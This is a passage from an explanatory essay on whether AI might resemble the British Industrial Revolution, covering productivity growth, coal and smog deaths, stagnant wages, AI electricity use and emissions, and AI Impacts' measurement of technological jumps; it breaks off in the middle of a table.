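Foreign customers received some of the benefit of cheaper British cloth. Textile production never accounted for more than about 15 percent of national income, but it dominated exports, and British firms competed to sell the extra cloth. *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019) reports that the price of cotton textiles fell by about half relative to imported goods between 1815 and 1840. A given quantity of British exports bought about 44 percent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. British consumers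 gained from cheaper clothes at home, but Harley thinks they gained little from the growth of textile exports. The worse terms of trade limited what people in Britain could buy, in addition to the slow growth in what they produced.

### The earlier move out of farming

If the economy grew slowly after 1760 but was the most productive in the world by 1850, it must already have been fairly rich in 1760. Broadberry and his co-authors estimate that output per person rose about 60 percent between 1650 and 1750, before any of the famous cotton machines.

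Occupational records support this. In about 1600, two thirds of England's male workers were in farming and a fifth in manufacturing, according to figures that Harley cites from the Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure. By the mid-eighteenth century, before Hargreaves built his spinning jenny, farming and manufacturing each employed about 40 percent, and most of the manufacturing workers worked by hand.

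If more people already worked in industry in 1760, as these figures indicate, fewer must have joined it afterwards, so more of the later rise in industrial output must have come from higher output per worker. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, therefore raised his estimate of growth in industrial labour productivity, though it remained below the figures historians had used before the 1980s.

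Workers could leave the land because farming had become more productive. Between 1600 and 1750 the English population grew about 40 percent, while the number of men in farming fell about 10 percent. If diets and trade in food stayed the same, each man was feeding over 50 percent more people. By about 1840 British farm workers produced roughly as much per person as other British workers, whereas farm workers in the typical European country at a similar income level produced only about half as much as other workers there.

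These changes did not guarantee an industrial revolution. The Dutch had gone through them about a century earlier. In the 1670s only 40 percent of their workers were in farming, and by 1700 a third of the population lived in towns. Then the Dutch economy stalled, and the urban share fell during the eighteenth century. Adam Smith thought every country eventually reached the limit set by its soil, climate and situation. He believed Holland was close to its limit and saw no reason why England should escape the same fate.

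### When English productivity began to grow

Historians have better figures for wages and population before 1700 than for national output. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) uses those figures to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870.

The method relies on England having a fixed amount of land. When the population grew, farmers had to use poorer soil or work each field harder, so an extra worker added less and wages fell. After the Black Death of 1348 reduced the population, the survivors earned much more. Wages fell again as the population recovered between 1450 and 1600. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not risen in more than three centuries. That changed in the seventeenth century, when the country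 became able to support more people at a given wage.

In the simplest version of the model, the real wage is proportional to productivity ÷ workers^0.7. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the exponent by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. With this exponent, doubling the workforce lowers real wages by 38 percent if productivity stays the same. If the workforce doubles and real wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62 percent.

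The full model adds capital, epidemics and the effect of income on population growth. It also lets the importance of land change after 1760. The results for productivity growth per decade depend heavily on these choices:

| Version of the model | 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 3% | 16% |
| With capital and a changing role for land | 2% | 5% |

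In the version Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 0.2 percent a year for the next two centuries and about 0.5 percent a year after 1810. The starting date is uncertain. In the simplest version, there is a 60 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680. The number of days people worked rose considerably, and using data on it raises the estimated growth rates slightly, to about 0.3 and 0.6 percent a year.

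The large drop from 16 to 5 percent comes from the modest rise in land rents. After 1760 England's population and capital stock grew rapidly on the same amount of land. In the old economy, competition for that land would have driven rents up steeply. Because rents rose only modestly, Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land had become less important in production. They estimate that 1 percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760, but by only 0.29 percent by 1860. Population growth therefore put less downward pressure on wages, so a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain why wages went up.

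The model's starting point is debatable. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated land's weight in production from the effects of the Black Death and held it constant until 1760, when the data on capital begin. That leaves labour with a weight of only 23 percent in 1760, though Crafts puts wages at about 56 percent of national income in 1800. These weights need not equal shares of income, because workers and land are imperfect substitutes, but the difference is large. If land's weight had already fallen during the seventeenth century, the effect would appear in the model as productivity growth, and the model would place too much of the change after 1760.

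### How coal relieved the shortage of land

Until people burned coal on a large scale, almost everything they used came from plants or from animals that ate plants. Households needed woodland for fuel, carters needed pasture and oats for their horses, builders needed timber, and ironmasters needed forests for charcoal. These uses competed with each other and with food for land, so growth in one industry made growth in the others more expensive. Wrigley calls this an "organic economy". He estimates that all the plants in the United Kingdom could have captured at most as much energy each year as 40 million tons of coal contain. British miners dug up 287 million tons of coal in 1913.

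Coal relieved the shortage in stages:

1. Households burned coal instead of wood, and so did salt makers, whose pans kept the smoke away from the salt. One ton of coal a year replaced the firewood from roughly one hectare of woodland.
2. Makers of bricks, glass, pottery and beer learned to use coal without spoiling their products. Cheap bricks then replaced timber in house building.
3. Ironmasters switched from charcoal to coke.
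4. Steam engines turned heat into motion, so mine and factory owners could add power without growing more fodder.

By the early nineteenth century Britain produced more than 20 million tons of coal a year. Replacing it with firewood, at one hectare of woodland per ton of coal, would have required more land than all of England and Wales.

Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show how early the change began. The figures are in petajoules, each roughly the energy in 35,000 tons of coal.

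| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draught animals | 21 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 50 |
| Human labour | 15 | 27 | 30 | 42 | 68 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Coal already provided half the country's energy in 1700, before Newcomen had built his engine. By 1850 firewood had almost disappeared, but animals did more work than ever. Coal thus replaced woodland directly, but it saved fodder only by letting the economy grow without a matching increase in horses.

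Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall in land's importance mostly to the steam engine, but the timing fits poorly. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.014 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Coal used for heat is a better candidate for the early decades, since total coal use nearly tripled between 1750 and 1800, when steam engines were still rare outside the mines.

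The economists Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being close to a coalfield explained a large part of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. The coal had been there all along, which suggests that new ways of using it made the difference. City growth is only indirect evidence about national output, however, because people might have moved to the coalfields without producing more than before.

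The British evidence on output per person does not support the conclusion, drawn by some writers on AI, that replacing land would have been enough to cause the acceleration even without other gains in productivity. If the number of workers and the amount of capital both double while land stays fixed, total output rises 38 percent with the land weight that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for the pre-industrial economy, and 64 percent with their weight for 1860. Output per person therefore falls by 31 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

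In their model, wages make no lasting gains without productivity growth, and the declining importance of land makes the gains from that growth larger. In the version where days of work change, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land mattered as much as it did before 1760, and 19-fold if it mattered as little as it did in 1860.

The evidence that coal made land less important is also circumstantial. Bouscasse and colleagues measured rents, capital, wages and population, but left fossil fuels out of their equations. Imports could have held rents down too. Britain bought growing amounts of food and raw materials from abroad, including all its cotton, and so relied on land in other countries. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to estimate how much British land coal and imports each saved.

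### Whether "revolution" is the right word

Most of this evidence favours a gradual process. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviewed the research and again found a slow acceleration with no take-off. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) found that the trend in output per person was flat until the 1660s and then sped up twice, once before and once after the Industrial Revolution. Deane herself later described the acceleration as evolutionary.

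Wrigley agrees that growth was gradual but keeps the word "revolution" because he finds it remarkable that England's growth continued, whereas growth in the Netherlands had stopped. England's population was growing about 1.7 percent a year in the early nineteenth century, fast enough to double in just over 40 years. In earlier centuries, population growth anywhere near that rate would have made people poorer. Output per person still rose slightly, and coal allowed it to keep rising.

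In his 2014 handbook chapter *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark argues that English productivity growth rose sharply, from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800. He calls this "the blink of an eye" in human history. His 2024 chapter again puts growth near zero before 1800 and at modern rates by 1860. His emphasis has changed since his lecture notes of 2000, in which he suggested that the Industrial Revolution looked more and more like an isolated event in textiles.

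Clark's case is weakest for the period before 1800. In his long productivity series, England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and they trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which he corrected in 2016. Their estimate of growth between 1600 and 1800 is more plausible, given how many people left farming then.

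The two sides' estimates for the nineteenth century are closer than their language suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth reached about 0.5 percent a year, Crafts estimates 0.6 to 0.8 percent, and Clark estimates nearly 1 percent. Any of these rates would look like a sudden break when viewed over a thousand years, but people living at the time would have had trouble noticing the change. Even on Clark's figures, the growth rate took about half a century to rise by one percentage point.

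## Coal smoke, carbon emissions and stagnant wages

British output per person grew slowly in the late eighteenth century, but coal use grew about 2 percent a year, and nearly 3 percent a year in the half century after 1800. Emissions therefore rose much faster than average incomes. Wages may have grown even more slowly than output per person. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, forecasters should expect harms as well as growth, but they can't predict which harms without knowing what caused the earlier ones.

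### Coal use and carbon dioxide

Britain burned 20 million tons of coal in 1820 and 160 million in 1900, according to Our World in Data's *What the history of London's air pollution can tell us*. Coal use doubled every 27 years on average over that period. Railways and waterways made coal easier to deliver, and its price nearly halved between 1820 and 1850.

Burning a ton of coal releases roughly 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide, because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air. The carbon dioxide figures in the table are coal tonnages multiplied by that ratio. The tonnages for years before 1900 are converted from Wrigley's energy figures.

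| Year | Coal burned (million tons) | Carbon dioxide (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 5 | 12 |
| 1800 | 14 | 36 |
| 1850 | 59 | 150 |
| 1900 | 160 | 400 |

The first three rows cover only England and Wales, so the table somewhat overstates growth after 1850. If emissions rose steadily between the dates in the table, Britain released about 18 billion tons of carbon dioxide from coal in 150 years, more than two thirds of it after 1850. The world now emits about twice that total from fossil fuels every year.

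### How coal smoke became smog

Coal burns incompletely in an open grate, and some of the unburned carbon goes up the chimney as soot. Coal also contains sulphur, which burns to sulphur dioxide, an irritating gas. Wind usually carried the soot and gas away from London, but fog kept them near the ground.

*London Fog* (2018), by the economist Walker Hanlon, describes the weather that trapped smoke over the city. On a clear, calm night, the ground loses heat and chills the damp air touching it until the water vapour condenses into droplets. A layer of warmer air often lies above and traps the cold air, which is too heavy to rise through it. London also sits in a shallow bowl, with higher ground on every side except the east. The fog itself was harmless, but these conditions kept chimney smoke near the ground, and Londoners breathed it for days.

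Fog also helped turn sulphur dioxide into sulphuric acid. Chemists long disagreed about how this happened so quickly in winter, when there is little sunlight to drive reactions in the air. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent sulfate formation from London Fog to Chinese haze*, proposed that nitrogen dioxide, another gas from combustion, did the work inside water droplets:

SO₂ + 2 NO₂ + 2 H₂O → H₂SO₄ + 2 HONO

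They exposed water to the two gases in the laboratory and found that sulphate formed, but none formed with sulphur dioxide alone. Replacing the air in the chamber with pure nitrogen made little difference, so oxygen was not responsible.

The reaction slows as the water becomes more acidic. It continued in London because the fog droplets were large enough to dilute the acid. As the fog dried out, the droplets shrank and left particles of concentrated acid. In the haze over Beijing and Xi'an, where Wang and colleagues took their measurements, the particles are much smaller, but ammonia in the air neutralises the acid and keeps the reaction going. The researchers had no samples of London's air from 1952, so they inferred their account of that fog from chemistry.

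### How dirty London's air was

Nobody measured London's smoke regularly before the twentieth century, so historians have to estimate it. Our World in Data uses a series by the economist Roger Fouquet, in which the concentration of particles doubled between 1700 and the end of the nineteenth century. It peaked at 623 micrograms per cubic metre of air, compared with 450 to 500 in Delhi around 2000 to 2010. London's concentration has since fallen almost 40-fold.

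Most of the decline probably came before the Clean Air Act of 1956. Monitors recorded an average of about 140 micrograms between 1951 and 1962, less than a quarter of the estimated peak, though the estimate and the measurements may not be fully comparable. The annual number of foggy days recorded at a weather station in Brixton, south London, rose until the late 1880s and then fell. Several changes could explain the improvement. Londoners moved out to the suburbs, which spread the smoke over a larger area, and an 1891 law threatened smoky businesses with fines. Households also switched to gas for cooking. London's main gas company reported that 2 percent of residents had a gas cooker in 1892 and 69 percent had one by 1911.

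Deaths from bronchitis in London rose from 25 per 100,000 people in 1840 to 300 in 1890. Smoke cannot account for all of this 12-fold rise, because the particle concentration no more than doubled in two centuries. Doctors may have become more likely to record bronchitis as the cause of death.

### How many people coal smoke killed

Industrial towns had high death rates for many reasons, including dirty water, crowding and dangerous work. In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, Beach and Hanlon (2018) tried to separate the effect of smoke from those of other causes.

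"Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy" estimates industrial coal use in each of 581 districts of England and Wales by multiplying the number of workers in each industry, as listed in the 1851 census, by the coal that industry used per worker. It then compares these estimates with deaths in 1851–60.

Poverty or disease could still explain why districts with more coal had more deaths, so the Economic History Society's *Effects of coal-based air pollution on mortality rates* (2018) also compares places upwind and downwind of heavy coal users. If two similar towns lie equally far from Manchester, one to the east and one to the west, the prevailing wind blows Manchester's smoke towards the eastern town, but not its wages, sewers or factory accidents. The paper reports that places just downwind of heavy coal users had higher death rates than similar places just upwind.

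A one-standard-deviation increase in coal use raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 percent. In the most polluted places, such as Manchester and Sheffield, industrial smoke shortened life expectancy by more than 5 percent, or nearly two years if people there would otherwise have lived 35 years on average. Smoke accounted for about a third of the gap in death rates between towns and the countryside, which historians had mostly blamed on infectious disease, bad water and unclean food. These estimates leave out household fires, so they probably understate the total harm from coal.

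In *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, Hanlon estimates that the increase in industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 cut life expectancy by at least 0.57 years (about seven months). He values this loss as a one-time cost of between a third and all of a year's national output. Output per worker rose by roughly two thirds over the same period, so by this valuation the country gained far more than it lost, although the people who died early did not share in the gain.

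Hanlon's *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* finds that smoke from heavy industrial coal use also substantially reduced employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911.

Hanlon's *London Fog* uses the city's fogs as a natural experiment, matching fog records to deaths in 4,539 weeks between 1866 and 1965. Deaths rose during and shortly after foggy weeks, mainly from lung and heart conditions. Deaths from digestive diseases, which smoke should not affect in the short run, showed no such pattern. Heavy rain also keeps people indoors and disrupts transport, but it washes smoke out of the air, and its effects were roughly the opposite of fog's. This makes it unlikely that fog killed people mainly by keeping them from a doctor or causing accidents.

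Hanlon attributes just over 39,000 deaths to fog within four weeks of exposure, at least one in every 200 deaths in London over the century. Deaths stayed high in the following months, when they should have fallen below normal if fog had killed only people who were about to die anyway. He estimates about 78,000 further deaths over the next year, though he is less certain of that figure. Fog was deadlier when measles and tuberculosis were common, so the same smoke killed fewer people as those diseases declined.

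### The London smog of 1952

The worst episode began on 5 December 1952, when cold, still air settled over London for five days. Particle concentrations reached about 1,400 to 1,600 micrograms per cubic metre, ten times the average for that period.

The Ministry of Health put the death toll from the 1952 London fog at about 4,000. The ministry stopped counting on 20 December and blamed influenza for the high death rate that followed. Bell and Davis (2001) challenged this explanation in *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*. They estimated about 12,000 extra deaths from December to February, according to the University of Pittsburgh's account.

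The difference depends on 8,275 extra deaths between 21 December and the end of February, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. One general practice in Greater London found influenza in 6 percent of its patients that winter. Over many years, about 0.2 percent of its influenza patients died. Applied to London's 8.6 million people, these rates give about 1,000 influenza deaths. To explain all 8,275, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice the share of them.

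Influenza probably killed more than 1,000, since some patients never saw a doctor. The government estimated 5,655 influenza deaths across all of England and Wales in the first three months of 1953. Even if all of them had occurred in London before March, about 2,600 deaths would remain unexplained, for a total of 6,600. The official figure is therefore almost certainly too low. The higher estimate is less secure, because it compares the winter with a single earlier one that had no influenza epidemic. Ordinary winter smoke, which stayed above normal levels through January, may also have caused some of the later deaths.

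### Why effective laws took so long

English rulers had tried to limit coal smoke since the Middle Ages. Edward I and Elizabeth I both banned coal burning in London while Parliament was sitting, according to the London County Council. In 1821 Parliament passed a law that made it easier to take the owners of smoky steam engines to court. An 1847 act gave towns general powers over smoke, and an 1853 act put the police in charge of enforcement in London. Further measures followed in 1866, 1875, 1891 and 1926. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, 109 years after the 1847 act.

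The delay had several causes. Factory owners opposed strict rules. History & Policy identifies an ambiguous clause about the "best practicable means" of preventing smoke as a basic flaw in the acts from the 1840s to 1926. An owner could keep polluting by arguing that he had done what was practicable. Fines were low, and local officials often sympathised with employers. The Victorian Web suggests that local authorities hesitated to enforce the 1866 act because coal brought wealth to their regions.

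Some towns tried to reduce smoke. Bowler and Brimblecombe found that Manchester's committees and inspectors worked diligently, but sympathy for industry kept them from prosecuting offenders systematically. The available smoke-reducing equipment was also inadequate. Liverpool's council made a serious attempt to control factory smoke in the 1850s and 1860s.

Household fires would have made towns smoky even if the factories had been clean. Manufacturers complained, with some justification, that the law punished them and ignored these fires. In London, home heating and cooking caused most of the smoke. Inspectors could watch a few hundred factory chimneys but not a million fireplaces, and voters were attached to their fires. Davies's *Breathing Clean Air* describes how campaigners gradually turned their attention from industrial chimneys to "the Englishman's fireside".

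Each family's fire added almost nothing to the smoke that family breathed, so no family could clear the air by giving up coal. The damage was also hard to see in official statistics. The 39,000 deaths Hanlon found come to about 390 a year in a city where tens of thousands died annually, and he needed a century of weekly records to find them. In 1952 the deaths came all at once, and the government could no longer treat them as part of an ordinary winter.

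The 1952 smog prompted Parliament to pass the Clean Air Act, which let local councils create zones where households could burn only smokeless fuel. Public grants paid much of the cost of converting fireplaces. People could comply because cheap substitutes were available by then, including gas and electric heating, which few Victorian families could have afforded. The change still took years.

### Why carbon dioxide is a harder problem

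People could see and smell coal smoke, and it fell most heavily on the places that produced it, so a city that banned it got most of the benefit. Smoke particles also leave the air within days or weeks, so if Londoners halved their smoke, the air soon contained about half as much.

Carbon dioxide is invisible and spreads around the planet, and much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Warming depends mainly on the total amount people have ever released, so if every country halved its emissions tomorrow, the planet would keep warming, only more slowly. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

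Our World in Data presents London as an example of the "environmental Kuznets curve", the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it becomes rich. London's smoke fits that pattern well. But even if a country's carbon emissions follow the same curve, the carbon dioxide it has already released stays in the air. The history of smog therefore gives little reason to expect that countries will undo the damage from carbon dioxide once they can afford to.

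### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book. He thought that industry had greatly increased output while wages stood still. Allen (2009) named this period "Engels' pause" after him. An Engels' pause is a period in which output per worker rises but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) barely rise.

Allen calculated that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. If wages had kept pace, workers in 1840 would have earned 30 percent more than they did. The pattern then reversed. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. His annual growth rates show that wages lagged most between 1800 and 1830:

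| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent in the mid-nineteenth. The share going to owners of capital rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent.

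Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. It depends on a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is how readily one can replace the other as their relative cost changes. He put it at about 0.2, meaning that employers could do little to replace capital with workers even when capital became expensive. Each new industrial job needed equipment, and the worker needed a house in a town with streets and drains. The process ran as follows:

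1. New technology made each worker more productive, which had the same effect as adding workers. Capital became scarce in comparison.
2. Because employers could not easily manage with less capital, its owners received most of the gain.
3. Workers saved almost nothing, whereas capitalists invested about a fifth of their income. Higher profits therefore raised investment, from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s.
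4. By the middle of the century the supply of capital had caught up, and wages began to rise with productivity.

The model reproduces the stagnation and later recovery of wages, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Allen fitted the model in a way that fixed wages in 1770 and 1860. The real wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker, and Allen set the shares to match those two years and adjusted the technology to match output. The better evidence is that the model predicted when wages would stagnate between those dates and followed their rise after 1860 fairly well.

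#### What historians dispute

Gregory Clark thinks output grew more slowly than Allen estimates, but he built a new cost-of-living index that makes real wages grow faster. On his figures, manual workers gained more than other people. Allen replied that some of Clark's price series were better than the older ones but others were worse, and that an index combining the best of both stays close to the older index. He also ran his model with Clark's wages and still found a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

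Another dispute is about which prices to use. Economists measure output with the prices of everything the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper. They measure real wages with the prices of what workers bought, mainly food and housing. Suppose cloth halves in price and bread does not, while an employer's revenue and wage bill stay the same. Output per worker, measured in cloth, has doubled, and the workers still receive the same share of the revenue, but they can buy little more than before. Crafts argues that this accounts for much of the gap between output and real wages, because labour's share of national income changed little.

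Allen's own figures partly support this. When he used each year's prices instead of fixed 1850s prices, labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, about half the decline in his main series. Some income moved to property owners, but less than the comparison of 46 and 12 percent suggests.

There was also little growth to share. A rise of 46 percent in 60 years is just over 0.6 percent a year, and Crafts later estimated productivity growth in the early nineteenth century at less than a third of Allen's figure. Crafts' figure is lower partly because he assumes that people worked longer hours. If they did so for the same real earnings, their pay per hour fell, so his lower figure does not necessarily mean the period was better for workers.

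Population growth matters too. When Allen ran the model with a constant population, wages rose almost in step with output, because owners did not have to equip and house so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone did not cause the pause. Other historians blame the wars with France, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high until 1846. Allen thinks these mattered little because his model works without them, but they could still have lowered wages in practice.

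### The handloom weavers

Average wages hide large differences between trades. Handloom weavers initially gained from mechanisation, because cheap machine-spun yarn created more work than they could do. Weaving was easy to learn, and their numbers grew quickly. By commonly quoted figures, a Lancashire cotton weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week just after 1800 and about 6 shillings around 1830. Food prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but by much less.

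Much of this fall came before power looms had replaced many weavers. Too many people had entered the trade, and competition from the early power looms pushed pay down further. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808 and again in the 1830s. Younger people found other work, but many older weavers stayed. The number of weavers fell from about 250,000 to about 40,000 by 1850.

Weavers were too small a share of the workforce for their losses to explain the stagnation of average wages. Around 1830 they made up about 3.5 percent of some seven million British workers. If 3.5 percent of workers lose two thirds of their pay and nobody else's pay changes, the average falls by little more than 2 percent. National statistics could likewise show healthy average pay while AI caused one occupation to collapse, and a boom in that occupation's work would not show that it was safe.

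### Whether AI could cause another pause

In 2019 the economist Timothy Taylor noted on his blog, the Conversable Economist, that the United States had also seen rapid technological progress, stagnant wages and rising profits in recent decades (*Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause*). The resemblance does not show that the causes were the same.

AI companies need enormous amounts of capital for chips and data centres, so owners of scarce capital could again take most of the gains. But the workforce in most rich countries is growing slowly or shrinking, and Allen's model produced almost no pause in wage growth without population growth.

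A larger difference is that Britain's new machines and buildings needed workers, and AI may not. That need made labour more valuable as capital grew, so wages eventually rose. If AI systems can do most of what workers do, employers can add computing capacity instead of hiring, and more investment could hold wages down instead of ending the stagnation. The recovery after 1840 is therefore good evidence about AI's effect on wages only if AI systems also need workers.

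### AI's use of electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030. At that rate, their use would grow by about 16 percent a year and double in just under five years, compared with 27 years for British coal after 1820. Not all of this electricity is for AI, since data centres also store files and run websites.

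Whether emissions grow as fast depends on how utilities generate the power. At the world's average carbon intensity in recent years, about 0.46 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating 1,000 terawatt-hours would emit 460 million tons. This is slightly more than the figure for British coal in 1900 in the table above, but a little over 1 percent of what the world now emits from fossil fuels. Victorian households had few choices except coal for heating, whereas a data centre can run on solar, nuclear or gas power without any change to its computers.

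### A climate model based on past industrial revolutions

Faster economic growth from AI could raise emissions much more than the computers that run it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, August 2026) estimates this effect by adding an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. In the model, AI raises productivity and lets capital do more of the work. It also adds emissions, but helps people save energy and adapt to warming.

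They considered two possibilities. AI might affect growth about as much as earlier information technology did, or as much as an industrial revolution. These are their results for 2100, assuming that governments do little to cut emissions:

| | No added effect from AI | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
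| Annual emissions (billion tons) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Warming since pre-industrial times | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

In the industrial-revolution case, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic benefits. With the best carbon tax, they cancel only about 1 percent, and warming reaches 3.3°C in 2100, slightly less than in the model's low-policy case without AI. Policy therefore affects the climate more than AI does.

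#### Testing the growth assumption

Ye and colleagues built the 4.1 percent growth rate into the model as an assumption. They estimated how much each past industrial revolution had multiplied growth, and chose settings for AI that produced a similar increase. For the first revolution, they used Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimate, a factor of 2.5. For the later ones, they used growth in world output per person.

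The table compares these factors with others that the historical estimates would support. It also shows what happens if AI adds the same number of percentage points to growth as the past revolution did, instead of multiplying growth.

| Historical estimate | Growth per year, before and after | Factor | 2100 growth if multiplied | 2100 growth if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English productivity, preferred version | 0.2% → 0.5% | 2.5 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
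| English productivity, with days of work | 0.3% → 0.6% | 2.0 | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| English productivity, land and labour only | 0.4% → 1.8% | 4.5 | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| British output per person, 1700–60 to 1780–1801 (Crafts) | 0.31% → 0.35% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| World output per person, second revolution | 0.54% → 1.20% | 2.2 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| World output per person, third revolution | 1.20% → 2.50% | 2.1 | 3.7% | 3.1% |

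History is therefore compatible with anything from almost no change to growth of 8 percent. The result depends most on whether AI is assumed to multiply the growth rate or add to it. If AI added as much to growth as the first Industrial Revolution did in the preferred estimate, growth would reach 2.1 percent, the same figure that Ye and colleagues use for AI that resembles information technology. Nothing in the historical record shows that a new technology should multiply the existing growth rate.

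The factors for the later revolutions are also weak because growth in the richest countries did not double when computers arrived. World growth rose largely because poorer countries caught up. The starting growth rate for the third revolution is the same as the rate for the second, which appears to leave out the years between 1914 and 1970, including the boom after the Second World War, when few firms had computers.

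The model also includes the growth of an industrial revolution but not its full effect on incomes. In the industrial-revolution case, automation raises capital's share of income by 5 percentage points by 2100. In Allen's main series, capital's share rose by more than 20 points in about half that time. The model has only one representative household, so it cannot show whether workers or owners receive the gains.

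Its emissions figures also depend on an assumption about electricity. Ye and colleagues assume that AI's emissions per dollar of capital fall faster than those of other industries until 2050, and at the same rate afterwards. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds about 40 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, roughly as much as the world now emits from fossil fuels. If utilities stopped burning fossil fuels well before 2100, most of those emissions would disappear, even if AI grew as fast as the model assumes.

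### Large side effects or familiar ones

British history is fairly good evidence that fast growth from AI will bring large side effects, though whether they will resemble those of the Industrial Revolution is a separate question. Britain's coal use grew about 30-fold between 1750 and 1900, and effective control of household smoke came half a century after that. If an economy grew faster, its government would have less time to notice damage and pass laws, unless the government also learned to act faster.

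The second claim needs evidence that the old causes are still present. Smog came from millions of coal fires with no affordable substitute, and Allen's explanation for low wages requires machines that need workers. AI might share neither feature and still do great harm in some other way. Similarly, people in the nineteenth century recognized some of coal's harms long before others. Victorian reformers knew about soot and lung damage and wrote laws against smoke. Those British laws were already decades old when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published his calculation of how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature in 1896.

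## Abrupt jumps in single measures of technology

The British economy took about half a century to raise its growth rate by at most one percentage point. Single measures of technology can change much faster. In 1858 the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut that to a few hours for a short message. If AI improves in jumps like this, people will have little warning before much more powerful systems arrive. The most thorough evidence on how often such jumps happen comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers collected cases between 2015 and 2020.

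### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggested examples of discontinuous progress, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offered rewards, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* puts at $50 to $500. For each suggestion, the researchers looked for historical data on measures that people might care about. They excluded measures that somebody could invent just to contain a jump, such as one grocery's weekly seltzer deliveries to a particular street. They had not finished with about fifty of the suggestions when they wrote up the method. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, ranging from ship size to syphilis deaths.

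They sized each jump in years of earlier progress, minus the time that had actually passed:

Discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the researchers compared percentage growth instead. Because this method subtracts the elapsed time, a measure can stand still for a century and then catch up with its earlier trend in one jump without showing a discontinuity.

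They called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth more. They called it "robust" if the earlier record was regular enough for the new point to be a clear break from it. The data for book production in Western Europe show four jumps of more than a century, but none is robust, because the data points are 50 or 100 years apart and the series is noisy.

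These rules leave room for judgment. A researcher decided where each trend began and whether to extend it as a straight line or an exponential curve. After a single jump, the group usually kept forecasting from the old trend, and switched to a faster one only after two jumps in a row. Grace expected more checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three events from the list of large robust cases.

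### The ten largest clear cases

Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century:

| Year | Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BCE | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Largest ship | about 400 |
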